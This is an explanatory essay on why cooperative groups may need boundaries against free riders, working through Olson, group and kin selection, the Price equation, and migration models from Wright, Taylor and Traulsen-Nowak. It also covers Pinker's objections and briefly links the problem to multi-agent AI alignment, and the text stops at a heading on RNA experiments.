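# Group selection and the membrane problem: free riders, boundaries and shared goals

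## What does it mean for a group to need a boundary?

Villages, firms and colonies of cells all depend on goods that their members produce together. A *cooperator* gives something up to produce a benefit for its group, while a *free rider* takes the benefit without contributing its share. The membrane problem is the claim that a group can go on acting for shared goals only if it has a *boundary*, or membrane, that keeps free riders out. A boundary can be anything that determines who is a member, such as a cell wall, an entry rule or a demanding initiation.

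Suppose ten households share a pasture that anyone may enter, and the grass stays good only if people clear the ditches. A household that spends a day clearing loses 1 unit of value and adds 3 to the value of the grazing, which is split equally among everyone who grazes (the figures are invented). If all ten households work, each gets 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. If one stays home while the other nine work, it gets 2.7 and loses nothing. Each household does better by staying home whatever the others do, but if all ten stay home, nobody gains.

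Now ten strangers arrive with cattle but don't help dig the ditches. The same 30 units of grazing are split among twenty households, so each gets 1.5, which leaves each working household 0.5 ahead after subtracting its labor. The workers would break even with twenty strangers and lose with twenty-one, at which point they would do better to give up both the ditches and the grass.

The general argument runs like this:

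1. Shared goals need contributions that cost the contributor something.
2. A free rider gets the benefit and skips the cost, so it does better than the contributors beside it.
3. If free riders can enter freely, their share of the group rises until the contributors give up, leave or die out.
4. So a group that lasts must keep free riders out.

Each step of this argument depends on a condition. Some shared goals require no sacrifice. If two friends agree to meet at "the cathedral" and go to different cathedrals, they fail because they lack information, not because either is free riding. Free riders also have an advantage only if nobody acts against them. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, write that free riding outcompetes cooperation "absent countermeasures", and much of the later argument is about that condition.

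How much harm entrants do depends on the good the group shares. A cow that joins a pasture eats grass that the other cows could have eaten, but one more ship steering by a lighthouse takes no light from the others (economists call such a good nonrival), and the people who pay for the oil lose nothing. In evolution, a free rider can harm contributors even when the good is nonrival, because natural selection works on relative success. The first tenet in the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson's *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017) is that an organism need only do better than others in its vicinity, however well or badly it does in absolute terms. A free rider that puts the energy it saves into offspring will therefore outbreed the contributors, though it took nothing from them. Among people, the damage can come through resentment instead. The Stanford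 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a "sucker effect", in which people hold back a contribution because they dislike others free riding on them, even when contributing would benefit them.

### Open goods, closed goods and Olson's problem

A *public good* is a benefit that nobody can stop others within reach from enjoying, such as clean air or street lighting. A *club good*, which the economist James Buchanan discussed in 1965, is a shared benefit from which a group can exclude non-members, such as a theatre performance. The open pasture is strictly a third kind, a *common-pool good*, like fish in the sea. Anyone can use it, but the grass that one household's cattle eat is no longer there for another's.

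Whether a good counts as open depends partly on how much it costs to keep people out. A cheap fence can turn a common pasture into something close to a club good, even though the pasture itself stays the same. Being able to exclude people does not by itself stop free riding. A tax-funded hospital could turn patients away, but if it treats people who dodge the tax, they still gain by dodging it.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the free-rider problem its first book-length treatment in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued against the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. Each person does all the work of their own contribution but receives only a share of the benefit, and that share shrinks as the group grows. In the pasture with ten households, a day's work returns 0.3 to the household that does it, and with a hundred households it returns 0.03. With two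 it returns 1.5, more than the 1 the household puts in, so self-interest is enough to get the ditches cleared. David Hume had seen this in the *Treatise* (1739–40), where he wrote that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the work to the rest.

Olson's remedy was to offer a private benefit only to those who take part. A union that offers its members discounted insurance gives workers a reason to pay dues that does not depend on their commitment to the cause. The better wages it negotiates may go to every worker in the plant, but only members get the insurance. This is a kind of boundary, though it excludes nonmembers only from a side benefit and not from the main one.

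In *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver raised a serious objection to the idea that large size harms a group. They argued that many public goods cost no more when more people enjoy them, and that a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it worthwhile to pay. If early contributions also raise the return on later ones, a few enthusiasts can draw in the rest. A group that funds a lighthouse may therefore save nothing by excluding newcomers, and may lose a future contributor.

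### Entry, benefit and decision

Saying that a group needs a boundary can mean that it should restrict who joins, who benefits, or who decides. For example, a village of ten households that share a pasture could refuse to admit an eleventh. It could instead let anyone settle but allow only those who cleared ditches this spring to graze their cattle. Or it could let newcomers settle and graze but allow only the founding households to vote on how many cattle the land should carry.

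A cell membrane largely does the first two jobs together, setting both what belongs to the cell and what benefits from it, because anything outside mostly misses what the cell makes. Human arrangements often separate the two. A theatre, for example, admits anyone with a ticket but gives the audience no say in the programme. Dionisio and Gordo, in *Controlling excludability in the evolution of cooperation*, treat the local exclusion of rivals from a resource as one way for individuals to protect their future use of it. Individuals can exclude rivals in this way by defending a patch, without any notion of membership.

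A charity, for example, can leave its benefits open to anyone and still have good reason to be careful about whom it hires and whom it lets onto its board. Its purpose is to help people who neither join nor pay, so reserving its benefits for contributors would defeat that purpose. These recipients are not free riders in any sense that threatens the charity, but an employee who draws a salary and skips the work is.

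The restriction on decisions affects shared *goals* more directly than shared resources. A household that grazes its animals without working leaves less grass for the others. If it also has a vote, it can help repeal the duty to clear the ditches, so that households that don't clear them no longer break any rule.

*Policing*, as distinct from maintaining a boundary, means detecting and suppressing free riding by existing members. Expulsion involves both, since the group must identify the free rider and then prevent them from rejoining.

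### The quarrel over group selection

Biologists came to the same problem while trying to explain restraint in animals. *Group selection* is change in a population that happens because some groups survive, grow or spread more than others. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards used it to explain why animals might limit their own breeding, to the group's benefit. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, similarly wrote of behaviour "for the good of the species".

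The weak point was *within-group selection*, the change that comes from some members of a group doing better than others. An animal that breeds without restraint among restrained neighbours leaves more young than they do, and its young inherit the habit. George C. Williams gave four chapters of *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) mainly to defending the thesis that "group-related adaptations do not, in fact, exist". In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins in effect described the membrane problem when he argued that even if a group of pure altruists did arise somewhere, it is hard to see what would stop selfish individuals from migrating in. By then the matter looked settled. According to Wilson, people who wrote about social evolution in those years practically had to declare that they did not invoke group selection in their models.

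Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober revived the idea in 1994 as *multilevel selection*, the view that selection can act on both individuals and groups. They accepted that free riders have an advantage within a group, but argued that a population usually consists of many groups, and that those with more cooperators contribute more offspring to the whole. This can outweigh the cooperators' losses within each group. Wilson and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson later summarized the argument as "Selfishness beats altruism within groups, altruistic groups beat selfish groups".

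Much of the remaining dispute is about how to calculate the effects of selection. The rival explanation of altruism was kin selection, in which help spreads because it goes to relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. W. D. Hamilton, who developed that theory, later reformulated it using George Price's equation, which separates selection within groups from selection between them. He found that selfishness beats altruism inside families too. Altruism spreads because families with more altruists contribute more to the next generation, and relatedness matters because it sorts altruists and selfish individuals into separate groups. Wilson quotes a 2014 review in which Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha report that most researchers on social evolution accept that kin selection and group selection methods give the same answer about gene frequencies.

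Wilson takes a side in this dispute, and his account of it is more optimistic than some. When Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked the kin-selection framework in *Nature* in 2010, 137 biologists signed a reply accusing them of misunderstanding evolutionary theory. The psychologist Steven Pinker remains firmly opposed to group selection, and argues in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that the idea makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it. Krasnow and colleagues ran simulations in which punishment sustains group cooperation and evolves by individual selection. Wilson objects to this reasoning. He argues that punishers are at a disadvantage to non-punishers in the same group, so calling punishment self-interested because it spreads in the population as a whole averages away the difference between groups that made it spread. Binghamton University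 reports that a review of 280 studies, co-written by its own emerita biologist Anne Clark, found selection at several levels at once, and not only in social species. That count is good evidence that the process occurs, but much weaker evidence about how often it is strong enough to sustain cooperation that puts the cooperator at a disadvantage.

The membrane claim does not depend on which camp is right. Both methods of accounting require *assortment*, meaning that cooperators interact with each other more often than they would by chance, and free *migration* (the movement of individuals between groups) tends to reduce assortment. The amount of migration that cooperation can survive has to be worked out with the mathematics of selection. A boundary is one obvious way to limit migration. But Wilson notes that migration can also make groups more different from each other, if individuals leave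 groups that contain few altruists.

### An old problem under a new name

"Membrane problem" is a convenient label, not an established technical term, for an idea that connects evolutionary biology, the economics of collective action and some recent writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act for the purposes that people intend. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues) lists "Tragedy of the Commons", "Free Rider Problem", "Social Dilemma" and "Multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma" as names for the temptation to free-ride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, reserves "tragedy of the commons" for cases where open access uses up a resource. None of these names refers mainly to entry into a group. The closest term is "freeloader", which *Solving the freeloaders paradox* (Avilés, 2002) uses for an individual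 that is eager to join groups and takes advantage of their more cooperative members.

Alignment research on this question is young. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time people work on treating institutions, cultures or the drives within a single AI as things to align. One start-up in this area, Softmax, takes the body as its model. Its *Align to flourish* describes liver cells and muscle cells as having different daily tasks but sharing the goal of the organism's flourishing, and the company hopes to bring about something similar among people and AI systems. An evolutionary biologist would probably question why that account leaves out cheating cells. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, start from the commons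 instead, and argue that individually aligned AI agents can still produce unsafe outcomes together when they share a finite resource.

### Necessary, or enough?

"A group needs a boundary" can mean that no group acts on shared goals for long without one. This is easily confused with the claim that a group will act on shared goals if it keeps free riders out. A group that acted on shared goals for a long time without a boundary would refute the first claim but not the second, which would be refuted by a group that kept free riders out and still didn't act on shared goals.

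A single lasting group that lets anyone join and has shared goals that demand sacrifice from its members would refute the claim that such groups need a boundary. There are reasons to expect such groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts remedies for free riding by what they change, and a fence, which removes the option of unrestricted use, is only one of them. A group can also punish free riders until free riding no longer benefits them, as Thomas Hobbes proposed, although somebody must then take on the burden of watching and punishing. Or it can change what its members want, so that they would be ashamed to free ride.

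The claim that a group needs a boundary is worth testing only if it means that the group turns away some who would otherwise come in, or shuts them out from the benefit. A defender of the claim can answer that punishment presupposes membership, since a penalty has to fall on somebody within reach. But if everyone within reach of a penalty counts as inside the boundary, every group that punishes has one by definition, and no observation could count against the claim.

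A boundary is probably not enough, because free riders also arise inside it. A mutation can turn a cell in a colony into a free rider, and a villager can decide to stop cooperating. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on natural selection from a training programme for alignment researchers, says that to become a single unit of selection, a patch of cooperating organisms would need to exclude outside defectors, police defections that arise from breaches or mutations, and suppress internal competition. A boundary keeps out outside defectors. It may also help with policing, since organisms shut in together have more reason to police each other, but they still have to do it themselves.

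A group with no free riders can still fail to act. Hobbes's subjects would all be better off under some sovereign, but they can still go to war over which one. Ten households, all willing to dig, may never agree whether the land should carry sheep or cattle, and a fence doesn't settle that disagreement. Theories of group agency try to explain how a group comes to hold a goal as a unit. If the households do agree, they may agree on something bad, such as diverting the stream from the village below.

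## How much mixing between groups can cooperation survive?

Suppose a population consists of two groups of 100 members each. The first has 80 cooperators and the second has 20, so half the population cooperates. Each member leaves 1 + 4x offspring, where x is the share of cooperators in its group, except that cooperating reduces a member's own offspring by one. Offspring behave like their parent.

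In the first group, a free rider leaves 4.2 offspring and a cooperator leaves 3.2. The 80 cooperators have 256 offspring and the 20 free riders have 84, so the cooperators' share falls from 80% to 75.3%. In the second group, a free rider leaves 1.8 offspring and a cooperator leaves 0.8, so the cooperators' share falls from 20% to 10%. But 272 of the 500 offspring in the two groups are cooperators, so their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 54.4%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the more cooperative group had 340 offspring and the other had only 160, so the more cooperative group counts for more in the total.

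With a leaky boundary, a share of each group goes into a common pool before anyone reproduces, and each group gets back the same number of individuals, drawn at random from the pool. Since half the pool are cooperators, both groups move towards 50% cooperators.

| Share of each group replaced | Cooperators after mixing | Cooperators after reproduction | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% and 20% | 75.3% and 10% | 54.4% |
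| One sixth | 75% and 25% | 69.2% and 14.3% | 50% |
| One half | 65% and 35% | 57.3% and 23.9% | 43.6% |
| All | 50% and 50% | 40% and 40% | 40% |

Replacing one sixth of each group cancels the cooperators' gain, and replacing more turns it into a loss. The groups still differ at that point (75% cooperators against 25%), but the difference in output only just makes up for what cooperators lose inside each group.

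The cooperators' gain doesn't last even if the two groups never exchange a member. If nothing limits the groups' growth, the cooperators' share of the population goes from 50% to 54.4%, 59.1%, 58.8%, 53.4% and, in the fifth generation, 44.8%. The second group soon has little effect on the total, while free riders keep gaining share inside the first. The early rise depends on the initial difference between the groups, so cooperation lasts only if something keeps recreating that difference.

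### The Price equation

George Price's equation, with which Hamilton separated selection between groups from selection within them, reads as follows for groups of equal size:

w̄ Δp = Cov(W, P) + E[W ΔP]

P is the share of cooperators in a group, and W is the average number of offspring its members leave. Cov(W, P) is the covariance of the two across groups, which is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. ΔP is the change in P within a group over one generation, and E is the average over all groups, so the second term measures how much cooperators lose to free riders in their own group. On the left, Δp is the change in the cooperators' share of the whole population, and w̄ is the population's average number of offspring per member.

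In the sealed example, W is 3.4 in the first group and 1.6 in the second. The between-group term is 0.27 and the within-group term is −0.16, for a sum of 0.11. Dividing that by the average of 2.5 offspring gives 0.044, the rise of 4.4 percentage points.

The equation also shows how different groups need to be. Let c be the cost to a cooperator and b the total benefit it produces, spread evenly over the group with itself included. (In the example c is 1 and b is 4, because each cooperator adds 0.04 offspring to each of 100 members.)

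1. A group's average output is W = 1 + (b − c)P, so the between-group term equals (b − c)V_B, where V_B is the variance of P across groups.
2. Inside a group, W ΔP equals −cP(1 − P). P(1 − P) is the variance among that group's members, and its average over groups is V_W, so the within-group term equals −cV_W.
3. Cooperators therefore increase if (b − c)V_B is greater than cV_W, which rearranges to bV_B > c(V_B + V_W).
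4. Dividing both sides by b and by the total variance gives c/b < V_B/(V_B + V_W).

The right-hand side is the share of the total variation that lies between groups, which population geneticists write as F_ST. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if every group contains only one type. Cooperators gain when the cost divided by the benefit, c/b, is less than F_ST. In the example, c/b is 0.25 and F_ST is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. A leak that replaces a share m of each group shrinks the difference between the groups by a factor of 1 − m, and F_ST by the square of that factor. A leak of one sixth brings F_ST down to exactly 0.25, equal to c/b, and a leak of one half brings it down to 0.09. When the leak is small, F_ST falls by about twice the share replaced, so replacing 1% of each group removes about 2% of F_ST.

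Groups that form at random still differ a little by chance. With N members in each, F_ST averages 1/N, and the condition becomes b/N > c, so a cooperator's own share of the benefit must exceed the cost of cooperating. This is why Olson's households would clear the ditches out of self-interest in a group of two but not in a group of ten. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, similarly found that selfishness wins when randomly formed groups play a many-person prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the rest do), but that some other ways of forming groups sustain cooperation.

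### Counting migrants

The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how much difference between groups survives a steady trickle of migrants. In his island model there are very many groups, each with N breeding members, and in every generation a share m of each group consists of newcomers drawn at random from the whole population. Chance pushes the groups apart, because a small group's next generation never reproduces its current mix exactly, and migration pulls them back together. For a trait that selection hardly affects, the two settle at about

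F_ST = 1/(1 + 4Nm)

where Nm is the number of migrants that each group receives per generation. Group size matters only through that number. Chance acts more slowly in a group of 10,000 than in a group of 20, but one migrant is also a much smaller part of it.

With one migrant a generation, F_ST is 1/5, so the benefit has to exceed 5 times the cost. With ten, F_ST is 1/41 and the threshold rises to 41 times the cost. The 4 in the formula applies to organisms that carry two copies of each gene. For organisms that carry one copy, like the members of the two example groups, it becomes a 2, and the thresholds drop to 3 and 21. In either case, ten migrants a generation would rule out most costly sacrifices.

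Figures like these are the basis for a rule of thumb that biologists repeated for decades. In *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013) quote a review saying that group selection can prevail only if two populations exchange less than one successful migrant in a population's lifetime. They think the rule is wrong as a general claim, for reasons that depend on how cooperators behave. Whether the rule holds also depends on how, and how often, a successful group produces new members elsewhere. Two older models of groups that form and divide show why.

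### Haystacks and splitting groups

The biologist John Maynard Smith published the first of these models in 1964, in reply to Wynne-Edwards. In the model, as ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes it, mice live only in haystacks, and a single fertilised female colonises each one. Her descendants breed there for several generations, then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population, and start again in new haystacks. Some mice carry a gene for docility, which benefits the group in their haystack, and others carry a gene for aggression, which spreads at docility's expense within the haystack.

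Maynard Smith assumed that if even one of the four gene copies carried by a founding female and her mate is for aggression, aggression takes over the haystack completely before the mice disperse. Every haystack therefore ends up purely docile or purely aggressive. Docility can persist once it is common, but it has great trouble spreading while it is rare. If a tenth of the dispersing mice are docile, both mice are docile in only one pair in a hundred, and docility spreads only if an all-docile haystack sends out more than 11 times as many mice as any other. If half the mice are docile, it needs to send out more than 3 times as many.

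Before presenting the model, Maynard Smith listed three conditions that he thought group selection needed. Histories of Ecology (2012), a blog on the history of the field, suggests that he tried to build the model in favour of group selection. The first condition is that groups must be reproductively isolated for a time, because restraint disappears from mixed groups. The second is that one or a few founders must start each group, or no purely restrained group would ever exist. The third is that a group that has outrun its food must not immediately move in on the food of its restrained neighbours. In terms of the membrane problem, the first and third conditions put barriers around the members and the good, and the second supplies the differences between groups that the sealed pair of groups lost. Decades later, in an interview for Web of Stories, he still said the result showed that selection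 between groups can work, provided that groups are very uniform inside and different from each other.

His harshest assumption is the complete takeover. ProSocial World, which David Sloan Wilson helped to found, objects that this assumption makes docility as disadvantageous within a group as possible. The objection is fair, because how long a group stays closed matters as much as how tightly it is closed. In the two-group example, free riders gain on cooperators by a few percentage points a generation. If the groups had dispersed and re-formed after two generations, the cooperators' overall share would have been near its peak.

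Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, replaced the seasonal dispersal with groups that grow and divide. A population consists of m groups (here m is a number of groups and not a migration rate), and no group can exceed n members. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and their offspring join the parent's group. When a group passes its maximum size, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and another group, chosen at random, disappears to make room. If selection is weak, splits are rare and there are many groups, cooperators have the advantage when

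b/c > 1 + n/m

where b is now the benefit to others and c the cost to the cooperator. With 100 groups of at most 10 members, the benefit has to be only 1.1 times the cost. With 10 groups of up to 100, it has to be 11 times the cost. Because splits are rare, most groups have become all cooperators or all free riders by the time they divide, so selection between groups has pure groups to work on.

Migration changes the condition to b/c > 1 + z + n/m, where z is the average number of migrants that leave a group during its lifetime. Ten migrants therefore add 10 to the required ratio, even though they may be spread over a long time. If a group of 10 splits after about a thousand births, or roughly a hundred generations, ten migrants amount to one every ten generations. In Wright's formula, that rate would barely raise the threshold above 1. It does much more harm in Traulsen and Nowak's population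 because groups there compete only when one of them splits, while individuals compete at every birth. The damage from migrants depends on how many arrive between rounds of competition among groups.

### When the surplus stays at home

Using Wright's F_ST in the Price condition assumes that a group with twice the output supplies twice as many members of the next generation. That assumption fails in his island model, because every island has a fixed number of places and a cooperative group's extra offspring mostly compete with each other for those places.

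*Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor 1992) models cooperation in a "viscous" population, one whose members don't move far from where they were born. Each patch holds N breeding females. A female can give up c offspring to produce b extra offspring, shared among all the females on her patch, including herself. Each young female then stays with probability s or moves to a distant patch, and the residents and newcomers on each patch compete for its N places.

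Taylor added up the effects of one altruistic act, weighting each by relatedness, which measures how much more likely than average two individuals are to share a gene. In the simplest case, offspring are copies of their mother.

1. The altruist loses c offspring of her own, which are related to her by 1.
2. The patch gains b offspring, which are related to her by R on average.
3. The patch now has b − c extra offspring. A share s of them stay and take places from others, and a share s of those who lose their places are natives, related to her by R.

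The act increases the number of copies of her genes if −c + bR − s²(b − c)R is greater than 0. R depends on how many stay, because two young females on a patch have either the same mother or different mothers who may both be natives. When Taylor substituted the resulting value of R, s cancelled out, leaving b/N > c.

Suppose that a patch has ten females and one in ten of the young leaves, so that each patch receives about one migrant a generation. Relatedness, R, is then 0.37. An act that reduces the altruist's fitness by 1 and produces a benefit of 5 has a net gain of about 0.85 (5 × 0.37 − 1) before competition is counted. The competition it causes among relatives takes away 1.2, so the altruist's genes lose overall. If fewer young leave, R rises, but competition among relatives also rises by just enough to cancel the gain.

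The remaining condition is the same as for groups formed at random. In Taylor's population, keeping strangers out therefore achieves no more than shuffling everybody would, because the same barrier keeps the benefits in. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) explains this using Hamilton's rule, which still gives the right answer if one measures relatedness against the local competitors. Helping a cousin does little for an altruist's genes if another cousin loses out as a result.

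A simulation described on LessWrong, a discussion forum, seems to run into the same difficulty. Altruism reduces fitness by 3%, a group of pure altruists does twice as well as a group of pure egoists, and groups have 25 members. When a member dies, the replacement comes from another group one time in five. Altruists and egoists then coexist. If group size doubles to 50, or the fitness loss doubles to 6%, egoists take over, and halving the benefit has nearly the same effect. The LessWrong post presents these results as proof of how hard it is to get group selection to work. The results also fit Taylor's condition. An altruist's own share of the benefit is about 4% in a group of 25, which makes up for a 3% loss but not a 6% one, and about 2% in a group of 50. Taylor assumed weak selection and a different life cycle, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the altruists in the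 simulation survived mainly because they shared in the benefit they produced.

Hamilton anticipated this problem. In a companion paper, Taylor (1992) quotes his 1971 remark that a model without "elastic expansion from vigorous areas" is "rather hostile to altruism". Much of the work since then has looked for ways that vigorous areas can expand.

Timing is one factor. Cooperation does better shortly before a population mixes than shortly after, because the extra survivors leave. Taylor found that if the young help each other just before they disperse, the condition is still b/N > c, but the benefit is spread over all the young on the patch. With 100 offspring per female, each helper gets back only a hundredth of b/N, so she can be making a real sacrifice.

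Cooperation can also benefit when individuals leave crowded patches. In *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, Kanwal and Gardner (2022) let each individual's chance of leaving depend on how many others are around it. Selection then favours a strategy in which the same number stay in every patch and the rest leave. Cooperative patches produce more young, but the extra young leave, so they don't add to competition among relatives. With ten breeders per patch and half of those that leave dying on the way, the formula requires the benefit of altruism to be about 2.7 times its cost, compared with 10 times under a fixed rate of leaving. Simulations of 50,000 breeders confirmed the pattern.

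Migration can help cooperation as well as harm it (Pichugin, 2015). A free rider who enters a group of cooperators is more likely to take it over than a cooperator who enters a group of free riders. But groups of cooperators are more productive and send out more migrants, and if migration is rare enough, those extra migrants can outweigh the free riders' advantage.

Cooperators therefore need a boundary that keeps free riders out but still lets the group's success spread, whether through emigrants, new settlements or the takeover of empty ground. In Taylor's model a single number, s, determines both the entry of free riders and the spread of success, so tightening the boundary accomplishes nothing. A village that never admits a stranger and never founds a second village may maintain its ditches well, but its practice of digging them will not become more common elsewhere.

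### Cooperators who stop when others don't

All the thresholds so far depend on the assumptions that cooperators keep cooperating whatever their neighbours do and that each additional cooperator adds the same amount. Schonmann and colleagues dropped both assumptions. In their model, each new group descends from an existing one, and more successful groups are more likely to be the parent, so a group's success does spread. Members play a public goods game repeatedly. Cooperators contribute in the first round, but in later rounds only if a large enough fraction of the group contributed in the previous round.

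Suppose that each contribution uses up 1 unit and produces 3, and that there are 100 rounds (the figures are invented). A cooperator among free riders loses at most 1 unit, because it stops after the first round. In a group made up almost entirely of cooperators, it gains nearly 2 units per round, or about 200 in total. It needs to land in such a group only about once in 200 times to come out ahead of the free riders elsewhere. Schonmann and colleagues showed that even when cooperators are rare, relatives cluster in some groups more often than a bell curve would suggest, so such groups do occur.

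Schonmann and colleagues calculate that this kind of cooperation can start out rare and spread even with about ten migrants per group per generation. They count it as altruism in a strong sense, because a cooperator would do better at any moment by switching to free riding. The result depends on activities that repeat many times in a lifetime, such as shared hunting, and on cooperators who give up quickly. If they take ten failures to stop, a hundred rounds have the effect of only ten. But the calculations assume a worst case for migration, in which migrants move at random and groups do not choose whom to accept.

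In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, Zhang and Perc (2016) simulated 400 individuals in competing groups of 20, with 27 possible strategies for responding to what others contributed. Following the Price equation, they used the variation in contributions within and between groups to gauge the strength of selection at each level. At first most of the variation was within groups, and average contributions fell from half of what members had to less than a tenth. Over the following generations, variation within groups shrank, variation between them grew, and contributions climbed to about 80%. The winning strategy was to give nothing when others gave little and everything when everyone else gave everything. When Zhang and Perc allowed only unconditional strategies, contributions stayed near zero. More migration or larger groups reduced cooperation here too, so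 conditional behaviour helps cooperation withstand mixing between groups but doesn't fully protect it.

Free riders can even be useful. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* presents a model in which groups with more cooperators survive better, while free riders out-reproduce cooperators within each group. In some cases, the cooperators last in the long run only because free riders have appeared. The membrane claim assumes that a free rider is always a loss to the group, but whether it is seems to depend on what else the group needs.

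### Why kin selection gives the same condition

The two-group example can also be described without mentioning selection between groups. Of the 100 cooperators, 80 live in a group that is 80% cooperators and 20 live in one that is 20%, so the average cooperator's group is 68% cooperators. The average free rider's group is 32% cooperators. The gap, 0.36, is F_ST. Multiplied by the benefit of 4, it gives the average cooperator an advantage of 1.44 offspring from its group's makeup, more than the 1 it gives up by cooperating. After a leak of one sixth, the gap is 0.25 and the advantage is exactly 1.

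Kin selectionists call that gap relatedness, or r, and they call the condition Hamilton's rule, rb > c. The rule is about who benefits from whom, and the calculation would be the same if cooperators met in some way that didn't involve groups. The group selectionist compares the two groups' outputs and subtracts the losses inside them, while the kin selectionist compares the average cooperator with the average free rider across the population. Both count the same 500 offspring, so they get the same answer.

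*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, which applies the Price equation to bacteria, treats the two theories as equivalent on these grounds and criticizes only the older kind of group selection, which left out competition inside groups. Others accept the mathematics but deny that it settles much. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of such models. Of the 68 that discussed whether the two approaches are equivalent, 39 said that it depends on the case or gave a mixed answer, 14 accepted that the mathematics is equivalent but held that the explanations differ, 12 accepted equivalence without that reservation, and 3 rejected it. One author did all the classifying, so the exact counts may be somewhat off, but outright rejection is clearly rare.

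The rest disagree mostly about causation. Suppose some deer run fast, and speed helps only the deer that has it. If the fast deer happen to live in one herd and the slow deer in another, the fast herd leaves more young. The between-group term of the Price equation is then positive, even though belonging to a herd made no difference to any deer. Martins and Nomura therefore warn against inferring the levels at which selection acts from the equation alone.

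An alternative method, contextual analysis, tests whether the make-up of an individual's group affects its success after accounting for its own behaviour. There is no such effect for the deer, but for the two groups of 100 the method gives a group effect of 0.36 and an individual effect of −0.25, where the Price equation gave 0.27 and −0.16. Both pairs add up to 0.11. Biologists can therefore use either method to predict how common cooperation will be next year, but to say how much of the change was due to groups, they first have to decide what counts as a group effect.

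### Pinker's objections

Wilson and Wilson open their case for multilevel selection with a passage in which Darwin wrote that high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe but give the tribe an "immense advantage" over other tribes. Pinker rejects this explanation of human nature, and not only because he thinks the term "group selection" is confusing.

His theoretical argument is close to the membrane problem. A tendency to sacrifice oneself for the group, with no compensating benefit to oneself or one's relatives, would lose out to "any immigrant or mutant that favored itself at the expense of the group". He allows one exception, where groups produce new groups faster than their members have children, but considers it unlikely in practice.

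The models above don't support so narrow an exception. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, groups split far less often than their members reproduce, and cooperators can still win if migration is even rarer than splitting. One immigrant doesn't always decide the outcome either. In the two-group example, cooperators could withstand the replacement of up to a sixth of each group. Pinker's view of how often the conditions hold is better supported. Wright's and Taylor's results make it unlikely that people who would cooperate whatever others did, at a substantial sacrifice, could persist in populations that exchange several migrants a generation and can't expand.

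Pinker also argues that groups don't do what natural selection requires. Genes make faithful copies of themselves, copying errors arise regardless of their effects, and success means having more copies. The Roman Empire grew by conquering its neighbours with institutions that people had designed on purpose, not by splitting off many small Roman Empires with random alterations. Pinker thinks that calling this selection adds nothing to what historians already say, just as "tire selection" would add nothing to an account of why drivers switched to radials.

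Part of the reply is that "group selection" refers to two different processes. Martins and Nomura distinguish models in which groups themselves multiply or die out from models in which a trait becomes more or less common among individuals, and groups matter because they affect how well those individuals do. Pinker's requirements apply to the first kind. In the two-group example neither group copies itself, yet the grouping determines whether cooperators increase. Pinker answers that models of the second kind are really about individual selection in the context of groups, and that the modeller has arbitrarily decided not to count the benefit an individual gets from its group as part of its own fitness. But a cooperator in those groups of 100 gives up 1 offspring to contribute and gets back only 0.04 from its own contribution, so it would do better by free riding in either group. The average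 cooperator still does better than the average free rider because of how cooperators are distributed between the groups, so it is odd to call this "individual selection" without mentioning the grouping.

The Price equation doesn't require variation to be blind, so it also covers deliberate design. It applies whether a village stumbles on a rule about ditches or a council invents one, as long as villages with the rule do better and the rule persists. But it applies to any population of things that differ and persist, even tires, so it can't show by itself that the rule suits its purpose because of selection among groups rather than the council's good sense. For cultures, the useful question is how much of the variation in norms lies between groups, which researchers have measured.

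In his last argument, Pinker says that if selection had shaped people to benefit their groups at their own expense, they should make sacrifices spontaneously and without reward, as a bee does when it stings. He finds instead that warriors in small societies prefer ambushes to pitched battles, that early states relied on slavery and terror, and that modern armies have needed conscription and the threat of execution. Soldiers who do die for others usually die for a few comrades they regard as brothers. In his view, organised groups beat selfish ones, and groups become organised largely because powerful people reward and coerce the rest.

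This counts against the idea that people have an instinct for unconditional sacrifice. It counts much less against the conditional cooperators described by Schonmann and colleagues and by Zhang and Perc, who also stop giving when others stop. Pinker accepts that a group that coerces its members effectively might expand at its neighbours' expense. He regards that as ordinary history, while a multilevel selectionist would ask what keeps the coercion going when each member would rather leave enforcement to others.

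## What happens to molecules and cells with and without a boundary?

Experimenters can grow the same molecules or cells with and without walls between them, a comparison they can't make with a village's history. The simplest tests use RNA, a chain of units called nucleotides that can carry genetic information and fold into a catalyst. Many researchers think RNA was copying itself before cells existed, in which case free riders probably existed before membranes.

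### Why short RNAs win in a mixed solution

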